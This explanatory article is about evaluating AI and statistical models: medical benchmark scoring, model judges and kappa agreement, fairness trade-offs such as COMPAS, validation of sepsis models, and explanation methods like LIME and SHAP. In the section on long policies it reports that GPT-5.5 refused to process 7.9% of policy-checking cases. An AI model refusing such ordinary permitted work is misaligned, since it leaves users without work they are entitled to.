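The formula can reward uneven performance. Suppose one model meets 15 criteria in each of two cases, while another meets 25 in the first and only 5 in the second. Both meet half the criteria overall, but the first model scores 29 and the second scores 38, even though the second gives one patient a very poor answer. Every patient should get appropriate care, so a hospital would also want to know how many answers fall below the threshold. The criteria are also unweighted, so missing an overdose warning lowers the score no more than missing a reminder about follow-up. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe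 advice to future work.

The threshold of 10 comes from physicians' performance. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded their answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria, or 34%, which is less than even the lowest-scoring model achieved. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.1, rather than physicians, graded the models.

Doctors also trailed most of the models on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors' answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians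 on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI both built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI also corrected the HealthBench values it had published for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

These scores measure how fully a written answer covers what experts thought worth listing, which is a different standard from the minimum that a patient can expect. Thorough answers score higher on a long list of criteria, and a busy doctor probably leaves out points that seem obvious, so the scores don't show that most doctors give inappropriate care. The models' low scores also need careful interpretation, because both benchmarks are deliberately hard. Zheng and colleagues dropped cases on which answers from three earlier models had met more than half the criteria, and about a third of the HealthBench Professional examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses.

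### Agreement beyond chance

An organisation that relies on a model judge needs to know whether experts would reach the same verdicts. The usual test is to have an expert and the judge rate the same outputs separately and then compare the results. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two raters who approve most outputs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

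```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Suppose an expert and a model judge each rate 100 refusal letters:

| | Judge: compliant | Judge: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: compliant** | 60 | 10 |
| **Expert: not compliant** | 10 | 20 |

The expert and the judge each mark 70% of the letters compliant, and they agree on 80%. Two raters giving verdicts at random at those rates would both say "compliant" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "not compliant" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that approved every letter would agree with this expert 70% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

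Correcting for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare. Suppose two raters each approve 95 of 100 letters and agree on 92. Their expected agreement by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Each rater rejects five letters, but they have only one rejection in common.

Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. In the table, the judge accepted 10 of the 30 letters that the expert rejected, and rejected another 10 that the expert accepted. These errors cancel out, so the judge and the expert both find 70% of the letters compliant. The lender could use this judge to monitor its letters as a whole, but for any one applicant there would be a one-in-five chance that the expert disagreed with the verdict. With only 100 letters, sampling error alone makes any kappa from about 0.34 to 0.71 plausible.

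A judge's test results also depend on which models produced the test outputs. Zheng and colleagues trained a second, smaller judge on 52,209 decisions that physicians had made about answers from 12 models, and tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. If the training and test answers had come from the same models, the judge could have done well by learning patterns specific to those models.

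### How well language models handle norms

Language models make several kinds of mistakes with norms, some of which matter a lot for a judge. One kind is purely logical. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now out of date, on 640 short problems about duties and permissions. Each problem asked whether a conclusion followed from a premise. GPT-4o was right 84.22% of the time without examples and 97.03% of the time with one worked example of each pattern, which was the best result.

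The models' main weakness was in inferring "permitted" from "obligatory", which is valid in the deontic logic KD. The wording of the test explains at least some of this weakness. One problem required models to accept that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference because a duty leaves no choice, which seems a fair reading of the English.

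Two other weaknesses are more worrying in a judge. GPT-4o scored 94% when the statements matched common sense but 72% when they contradicted it, which matters because real policies contain rules that look strange to outsiders. It also did worse on arguments such as "First-year students must submit assignments; Mia is not a first-year student; so Mia need not submit assignments." This argument is invalid because another rule might require Mia to submit them. The same mistake in the loan case would be to conclude that a loan can't be refused because it ends before the borrower turns 67, when the payments might still exceed 35% of income.

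#### Norms that nobody has written down

A model may also fail to identify which norm applies. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 9,000 household scenes. In a typical scene, someone asks a robot for "the mug" when clean and dirty mugs are nearby. The right choice is a clean one if the person is serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up. The models averaged 44% when they had to infer the norm. When the researchers listed the norms in the prompt, the average rose to 70.51%. GPT-4.1 rose from 59.62% to 99.6%, but a small Llama model still scored only 26.6%.

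Most of these models were small, newer ones have surpassed all of them, and household norms are simpler than professional ones. Still, stating the norm in the judge's instructions is easy and worth doing, even if the norm seems obvious.

An organisation without a written standard might instead show the judge examples of previously approved outputs. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) gives some reason for caution. An AI agent joined a group of agents that shared their answers to exam questions only with those who followed a hidden norm. The study used 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a certain symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", so the models couldn't have learned them in training. A second model studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's replies to fit in.

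The edited replies followed the norm 60.8% of the time when the norm required only a small insertion. The rate was 31.7% for norms that governed the whole reply, such as its length, and 17.2% for norms that required an exact count. Averaged over all norms, the rate was 68.5% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing and 34.5% when the smaller GPT-5 Nano did.

The models also copied the personal habits of individual group members, even when a habit used up much of the reply, such as opening with a sonnet when replies had a 200-word limit. A judge that learned from approved letters could mistake one clerk's favourite phrase for a requirement. However, the experiment tested whether models follow norms, whereas a judge has to recognise violations. Professional standards also have reasons behind them, which might make them easier to infer than an arbitrary symbol.

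#### Long policies and exceptions

Written rules don't solve everything, because a judge can still misapply them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave ten leading models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, along with policies of varying difficulty. A model got credit only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation had broken:

| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
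|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Rules with exceptions and extra conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| Similar rules in invented terminology | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The scores also understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one error makes the whole list count as wrong. A model that judges 96.4% of rules correctly, with independent errors, would return a perfect list for about 56% of policies with 16 rules and 35% of policies with 29, which is close to GPT-5.5's results. The additional rules could therefore explain much of the first drop, but not the second, because the same model would still score about 30% with 33 rules.

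However, exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models in the second type of policy. Models often applied an exception when a phrase resembled its condition, without checking the rest of the context. In the loan case, a model making this error would apply R2 when the file mentions a co-signer, without checking that the co-signer is under 55.

Giving GPT-5.5 one rule at a time, with the related rules already picked out, raised its score on policies with exceptions from 35.3% to 51.5% but lowered its score on independent rules from 54.0% to 47.8%. When it had to read whole policies, GPT-5.5 also refused to process 7.9% of the cases, which the scores exclude. An organisation using such a judge would need another way to check those cases.

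#### Reasons before a verdict

A judge can also write its reasons before giving a verdict. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small judges at the bank Capital One to check users' requests against any list of policies. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged requests that break a policy with the share of violations that the judge catches. On policies that the main version had not seen in training, F1 was 86.6 when it gave only verdicts and 88.2 when it wrote reasons first, but the average time per request rose from 2.64 to 11.55 seconds. When it wrote reasons only for policies it classed as difficult, F1 was still 88.2 and the average time was 7.45 seconds.

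The gain is small because giving reasons can also introduce errors. Late in training, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts on the same items with and without reasons. Giving reasons corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. A reviewer can check written reasons, although they may not match what produced the verdict.

### Judges that share the errors they should catch

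A common objection to model judges is that they make the same mistakes as the models they judge. If a model learned an outdated drug dose from its training data, a judge trained on similar text may well accept that dose. The risk is probably greater when the two models are closely related, as in the Chinese medical benchmark, where GPT-5.1 graded GPT-5.2. If a physician has written the correct dose into a rubric, the judge only has to compare two numbers, but the rubric doesn't help with errors that none of its criteria cover.

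Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SafePyramid*, three models voted on whether each rule had been broken, and no model checked a policy it had written. If three judges each err on 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but on 10% when they always err on the same cases. To find out how much the errors of a particular set of judges overlap, someone has to compare all of them with experts on the same cases.

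Zhang and colleagues report that experts were over 90% consistent with the models' verdicts on a sample. Conversations broke about a third of the independent rules, so chance agreement on these rules would be about 55%. If the 90% refers to individual rules of this type, kappa would be a good 0.78 or so. But the experts were also reviewing the models' reasons, which may have influenced them, so separate ratings would be stronger evidence.

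A more general objection is that every validator needs validating. In *ADAGUARD*, for example, a second language model rated the quality of the judge's reasons during training, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that this model has its own biases. The objection is correct and applies equally to formal rules, which somebody has to compare with the original policy. But the chain of validation can reasonably stop at a sample of cases that experts rate without seeing the judge's verdicts. This gives an estimated error rate, and people can decide whether that rate is acceptable for a particular use. They need to repeat the exercise whenever the judge, the policy or the mix of cases changes.

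### When experts disagree

Comparing a judge with experts is harder when the experts disagree with each other. Abrams and colleagues asked 210 members of the public to choose the object that a speaker meant in 120 household scenes. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the expected norm got the most votes or tied for first. Even in those scenes, only 31% to 65% of responses, depending on the norm, picked that object alone.

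Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic for more than two raters, ranged from −0.11 to 0.22, which suggests almost no agreement beyond chance but probably exaggerates the disagreement. The researchers calculated it from whether each person picked the expected object, which in these scenes was always the most popular choice or tied for most popular. When most ratings fall into one category, kappa can be low even if most people agree, as in the example of rare violations.

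Before evaluating a judge, an organisation should measure how well its experts agree. If two experts have a kappa of 0.5, it is unreasonable to expect a judge to reach 0.9 with both. Some disagreements come from unclear wording, which rewriting the criterion can fix. Others reflect different values, and a majority vote on these produces a single answer but hides that some competent people would have decided differently.

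Benchmarks often remove contested cases. Zhang and colleagues dropped any reviewed case that an expert found ambiguous or thought the models had labelled wrongly, and Abrams and colleagues discarded more than half of their scenes. This makes sense for a test that needs an answer key, but the resulting scores mostly measure performance on clear cases. A lender, for example, still has to decide on an application when its experts disagree. It would be better to send such cases to a person with authority to decide them, and to record the disagreement.

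### Whose norms the rubric expresses

A rubric reflects the standards of whoever wrote it. The criteria in the Chinese benchmark draw on local practice and include compliance with local regulations, so an answer acceptable in another country could lose points. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes rubrics, also written by physicians, that cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and communication. Physicians are the right people to judge whether a dose is safe, but it is less clear that they should have the final say on whether advice is respectful, since patients receive it.

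Suppose the refusal letter names the rule, blames nobody and recommends no payday lender, but doesn't explain how to ask for a review. Under the original rubric it scores 8 out of 12, or 67%. If applicants cared much more about the review and gave that criterion 9 points instead of 4, the same letter would score 8 out of 17, or 47%. Measuring agreement between the judge and the lender's experts would not reveal this problem, because both would be applying the lender's rubric.

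## Testing a whole system for error and unequal treatment

Checking for unequal treatment requires comparing many decisions, because a lender that waives R3 for only some applicants can discriminate even if every refusal follows its policy. Checking a norm about how often a system may be wrong also requires looking at many decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the lender approves 60 men and 42 women, with a valid ground on file for every refusal.

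The simplest comparison is the selection ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. Here it is 42%/60%, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, so this lender would fail.

The test is quick and doesn't require knowing who would have repaid, but it is crude. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women got loans, the ratio would be 0.67, and approving one more woman would raise it to 0.83. With 100 people in each group, chance is a less likely explanation, since it would produce a gap of 18 points only about 1% of the time. The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusal rates. A lender that approves 95% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it refuses women four times as often.

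The lender might reply that the women who applied were more likely to default. Checking that reply requires data on outcomes.

### Error rates in two groups

Suppose a lender gives loans to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, while a model predicts in the background who will default. In group A, 500 people default. The model had flagged 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 who repaid. In group B, 200 people default. The model had flagged 140 of them, along with 60 of the 800 who repaid. If the lender had refused everyone the model flagged, the results would be:

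| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who default | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 70% | 88% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of those who repay whom the model flags | 30% | 7.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of those who default whom the model misses | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of those flagged who default | 70% | 70% |
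| Approval rate | Share of the group not flagged | 50% | 80% |

In both groups, 70% of flagged applicants default, and the model misses the same share of defaulters. But applicants who would repay are four times as likely to be refused a loan in group A as in group B. The model also fails the four-fifths test, because the selection ratio (group A's approval rate divided by group B's) is 0.63, below the required 0.8.

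Many models give a probability instead of a flag. Such a model is calibrated if, at every level of risk, people default about as often as it predicts. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. Calibration within groups doesn't guarantee equal PPVs, because the people above the cut-off can be mostly just above it in one group and mostly far above it in the other.

### Why the measures conflict

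Better engineering can't equalise the two false positive rates while leaving PPV and FNR as they are. To see why, take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*:

- *pN* people default, and the model correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them.
- Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 0.7, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones.
- Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who repay gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

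The result is a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse criminal risk scores:

```
FPR = p/(1 - p) * (1 - PPV)/PPV * (1 - FNR)
```

With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3 in both groups. The first factor is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 0.25 at a base rate of 20%, so the false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%. If the lender required a rate of 7.5% in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.7, the model would have to miss 82.5% of group A's defaulters instead of 30%.

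Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and to have the same average in both groups among people who turn out positive and among people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, the easiest way to meet the conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for making decisions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges too.

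### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, reporters obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and gives these results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

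| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the third row, where the two groups are nearly equal, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated. Chouldechova showed that both sides' figures were correct. The base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought the cut-off of 4 was too low, but the imbalance persisted at 7.

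The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely such a defendant is to reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to Northpointe, contrasting the tool's customers with the people it scores.

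Chouldechova noted that matching the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises its false positive rate to the first group's 26.9%, but reduces its PPV from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. The rates become equal because more people in the lower-risk group are wrongly flagged, while the number wrongly flagged in the other group stays the same. Using a separate cut-off for each race may also break a norm against treating people differently by race.

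*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the PPVs but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests and charges, while the tool is meant to predict crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, every number in the table could be misleading.

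### What people have argued since

One response is that exact equality was never a sensible demand. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets, in which researchers found many models that were approximately fair on several conflicting measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires base rates that are roughly equal or predictions that are nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because the measures conflict less when the groups' base rates are closer. In the loan example, base rates of 50% and 45% would give false positive rates of 30% and 24.5%, a difference many people might accept. Base rates of 50% and 20% would give false positive rates 22.5 points apart.

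Other work changes the proofs' assumptions. The proofs concern yes-or-no outcomes, but *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs a case with a numerical outcome in which calibration and balance both hold even though the groups' averages differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows for people changing their behavior in response to the rule, as borrowers might save more if they knew it would get them a loan. In its model, some rules give the groups both equal PPVs and equal error rates. By Chouldechova's formula, this can happen with imperfect prediction only if the rule makes the groups' base rates equal. A lender relying on this result would need good evidence that its applicants behave this way.

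The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness, and that calibration is the only common measure that might be. He imagines people who each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. In one room, half the coins have an 80% chance and half have 20%; in another, the chances are 60% and 40%. An algorithm that reads each label and predicts the likelier side treats everyone fairly, and the base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms. But its false positive rate is 20% in the first room and 40% in the second.

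Both halves of that conclusion have critics. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's case doesn't carry over to most automated decision systems in use today. That seems plausible, since lenders don't know an applicant's true chance of default, and a model may have worse information about one group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes the other half, arguing that we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that we shouldn't treat algorithms differently.

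Combining the measures into one score still requires choosing how much weight to give each. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) does this for COMPAS and finds that the overall verdict varies with the weights. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A test can establish that a system has unequal false positive rates, but whether that is worse than unequal PPVs depends on how being flagged affects people. Someone with the authority to set the norm has to decide this before the test begins.

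### Running a validation study

If the lender has decided that no group's false positive rate may exceed 10%, a validation study can test the model against that norm. The lender first writes down what the model is for and whom it will score, for example first-time applicants for personal loans of up to ten years. Results for existing customers might not apply to first-time applicants.

The lender then sets aside records for testing and doesn't use them in training. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes two common ways to split records in medicine. Splitting by patient puts all of one person's records in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't score well by recognising people. Splitting by time, for example by training on 2020 to 2023 and testing on 2024, is closer to how people will use the model.

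The cut-off for refusing a loan and the pass mark for the study should both be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise evaluators may be tempted to try several cut-offs and report the one that passes.

Held-out records come from the same place as the training data, so a good result on them may not hold at other sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies that also tested models elsewhere, and performance fell in all six. The drop was often small, but one model's false positive rate (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags) rose from 6% to 30% on a group of older trauma patients. It detected about the same share of real cases as before, so a hospital that checked only for missed cases wouldn't have noticed the problem.

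### A sepsis model in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The health-records company Epic sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, when hundreds of US hospitals were using it. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own material, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

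Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after tuning on each system's past records. For each system, they found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
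|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and its AUROC mostly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The cut-offs are the bigger concern. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, so each hospital has to find its own. Because Wong, Currey and colleagues chose the cut-offs from the study's own data, their results don't show how well a cut-off fixed in advance would perform.

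The measured detection rate also depends on which patients are excluded. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, although an alert may be of little use for someone who arrives already septic.

In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that measured performance also depends heavily on the method of counting. They ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and hid its alerts from staff. Counting each stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether a recent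 high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the first counts a patient with twenty false alarms only once. Local tuning probably helps, since Wong, Currey and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a method similar to the hourly count, over 12 hours.

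Accuracy would have been a poor measure here because only 3.3% of the Boston stays involved sepsis. A tool that never gave an alert would have been 96.7% accurate. At the recommended cut-off of 25, Epic's model was less accurate (about 87%), but it caught 62% of the cases.

The study also shows that fairness measures can conflict outside the courts. Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across races, and the PPVs were close, at 14.3% for white patients and 16.3% for Black patients. But the false positive rate was 15.3% for white patients and 6.0% for Black patients. The formula accounts for this gap, given that sepsis was twice as common among the white patients. Whether the higher rate puts white patients at a disadvantage depends on what a false alert leads to, which might be unnecessary antibiotics or just an extra visit from a doctor.

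### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes can still get worse later, as the economy, the applicants or medical practice changes. *TRIAGE* warns that this can happen without being noticed. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel therefore want validation before and after deployment. They also want independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems, and public funding for shared test data so that smaller firms can take part.

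Monitoring is hard when outcomes arrive late. A lender can calculate its selection ratio every week, but it may wait years to learn who defaults, and until then it can't calculate error rates. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes an earlier warning, which compares how much each input pushes the model's predictions up or down in new cases with how much it did in the training data. This could show, for example, that the applicant's postcode has replaced income as the most influential input. Such a change is a reason to check the model, though it doesn't establish that the model has become less accurate.

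Once the lender refuses everyone the model flags, it can no longer measure the model's false positive rate, because it sees outcomes only for people it lent to. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of flagged applicants and see whether they repay. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but that is reasonable because it learns whether it still meets its own norm.

### What an error rate leaves open

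A model that is 95% accurate over 100,000 decisions makes 5,000 mistakes, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which decisions were wrong. The mistakes might be spread evenly, or 3,000 of them might fall on a group of 10,000 people, who would face an error rate of 30% while everyone else faced about 2%. A breakdown by group would reveal this only if someone thought to check that group and it was large enough to measure. In the Boston study, the model caught 35% of the 54 patients under 34 who had sepsis, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

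Even a perfect breakdown gives error rates only for groups. In the loan example, the lender would refuse 500 people in group A, and 150 of them would have repaid. Each of the 500 can learn from the validation study that their refusal had a 30% chance of being a mistake, but not whether it was one.

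## Explaining how a model reached its output

An applicant who knows a lender's error rates may still want to know why they were refused a loan. People commonly look for the reason in four ways. They can read the model if it is simple enough, estimate how much each input contributed to the output, or look for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. If the system is a language model, they can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

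Reading a simple model gives an exact explanation of it, but the other methods can produce clear, plausible explanations that are wrong or misleading about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the output, whether or not the output was right.

To compare the methods, suppose the lender's model is this invented formula:

```
score = 10 + 0.01 * (income - 2000) - (age - 40)
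```

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. The applicant, who is 58 and earns €2,400 a month, scores 10 + 4 − 18 = −4, so the model returns a refusal.

### Models simple enough to read

The best explanation of a model like this is the model itself (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). Anyone can see that each extra year of age subtracts a point and each extra €100 of income adds one. Reading the formula involves no approximation, so the explanation is faithful to the model. Points tables and short decision trees (a series of yes-or-no questions) have the same advantage. The model must also be small, since nobody can follow a formula with a thousand inputs.

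The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models of this kind instead of opaque models with explanations added later. Babic and colleagues welcome simple models where they are available, but point out that they are hard to build for text and images, and that an equally accurate simple model may not exist. That objection is weaker for loans, where the inputs are mostly a fairly small set of numbers. A lender can build a simple model, measure how much less accurate it is than the opaque one, and decide whether the difference justifies using the opaque one.

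A readable model can still treat groups unequally. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) cites an experiment in which researchers built models mainly from inputs that people considered fair. The models became slightly more racist and less accurate. In the loan formula, the income term looks harmless, but its effect on men and women depends on how much the applicants in each group earn. The lender would have to compare approval rates for men and women to see that effect.

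### Feature attribution

When a model is too complicated to read, a feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both are post hoc, meaning a separate program produces the explanation after the model produces its output. They also treat the model as a black box, so they only need to submit altered inputs and record the results.

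#### LIME: a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For the loan, it would work like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the applicant's file, with different ages and incomes.
2. Run the lender's model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file.
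4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.
5. Report the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

Step 4 looks for the formula *g* that makes this sum as small as possible, where *f* is the lender's model and *z* is an altered copy:

```
sum over all copies z of   weight(z) * (f(z) - g(z))^2
```

The invented score is linear, so LIME would recover its coefficients, −1 per year and +0.01 per euro. With a more complicated model, the fitted line is accurate only for inputs close to the applicant's. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. The coefficients for one applicant may therefore be wrong for another.

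The result also depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original. Suppose LIME explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, for someone aged 75 on €2,400. Their score is −21, so copies with only small changes would all be rejected, and LIME would give both age and income a weight of zero. Chance also affects the result, because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper, identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

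LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish messages in an online group about atheism from those in one about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. The held-out test did not reveal the problem because its messages had the same headers.

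#### SHAP: sharing out the difference

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a $20 taxi ride. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging each person's cost over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

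For a model, the inputs take the place of the passengers. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's real values one at a time, and records how much each one moves the prediction. It then averages over every possible order:

```
contribution of input i =
  sum over all sets S of the other inputs of
    |S|! * (M - |S| - 1)! / M!  *  ( v(S plus i) - v(S) )
```

Here *M* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set *S*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

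Suppose the average applicant is 40 and earns €2,000, which gives a score of 10. Revealing the real applicant's age first changes the score from 10 to −8, and then revealing the income changes it to −4. In the other order, the score goes from 10 to 14 and then to −4. Either way, age contributes −18 and income +4, which add up to the total difference of −14.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions with three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof assumes a way of calculating *v(S)*, which requires filling in values for the inputs outside *S*. Twenty inputs also form more than a million sets, so in practice the software usually estimates the contributions.

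How SHAP fills in missing values matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender's model also takes 6 points off anyone over 55 who earns less than €2,200. The applicant earns more than that, so their score is still −4. But if SHAP fills in missing values from the average applicant and reveals age first, it tests a 58-year-old earning €2,000, who does lose the 6 points. Age then contributes −24 and income +10. Revealing income first still gives −18 and +4, so the averages are −21 and +7. The added rule therefore changes the applicant's explanation even though it doesn't apply to them.

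### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the loan, it might be "If you had earned €2,800 a month, the model would have approved your application." The score would then have been 10 + 8 − 18 = 0.

Wachter and colleagues find such changes with a search. The model stays fixed, and a program adjusts the applicant's values until the output reaches the target, while keeping the new file *x'* as close as possible to the real file *x*:

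```
minimise   lambda * (f(x') - target)^2 + distance(x, x')
```

The program raises `lambda` until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

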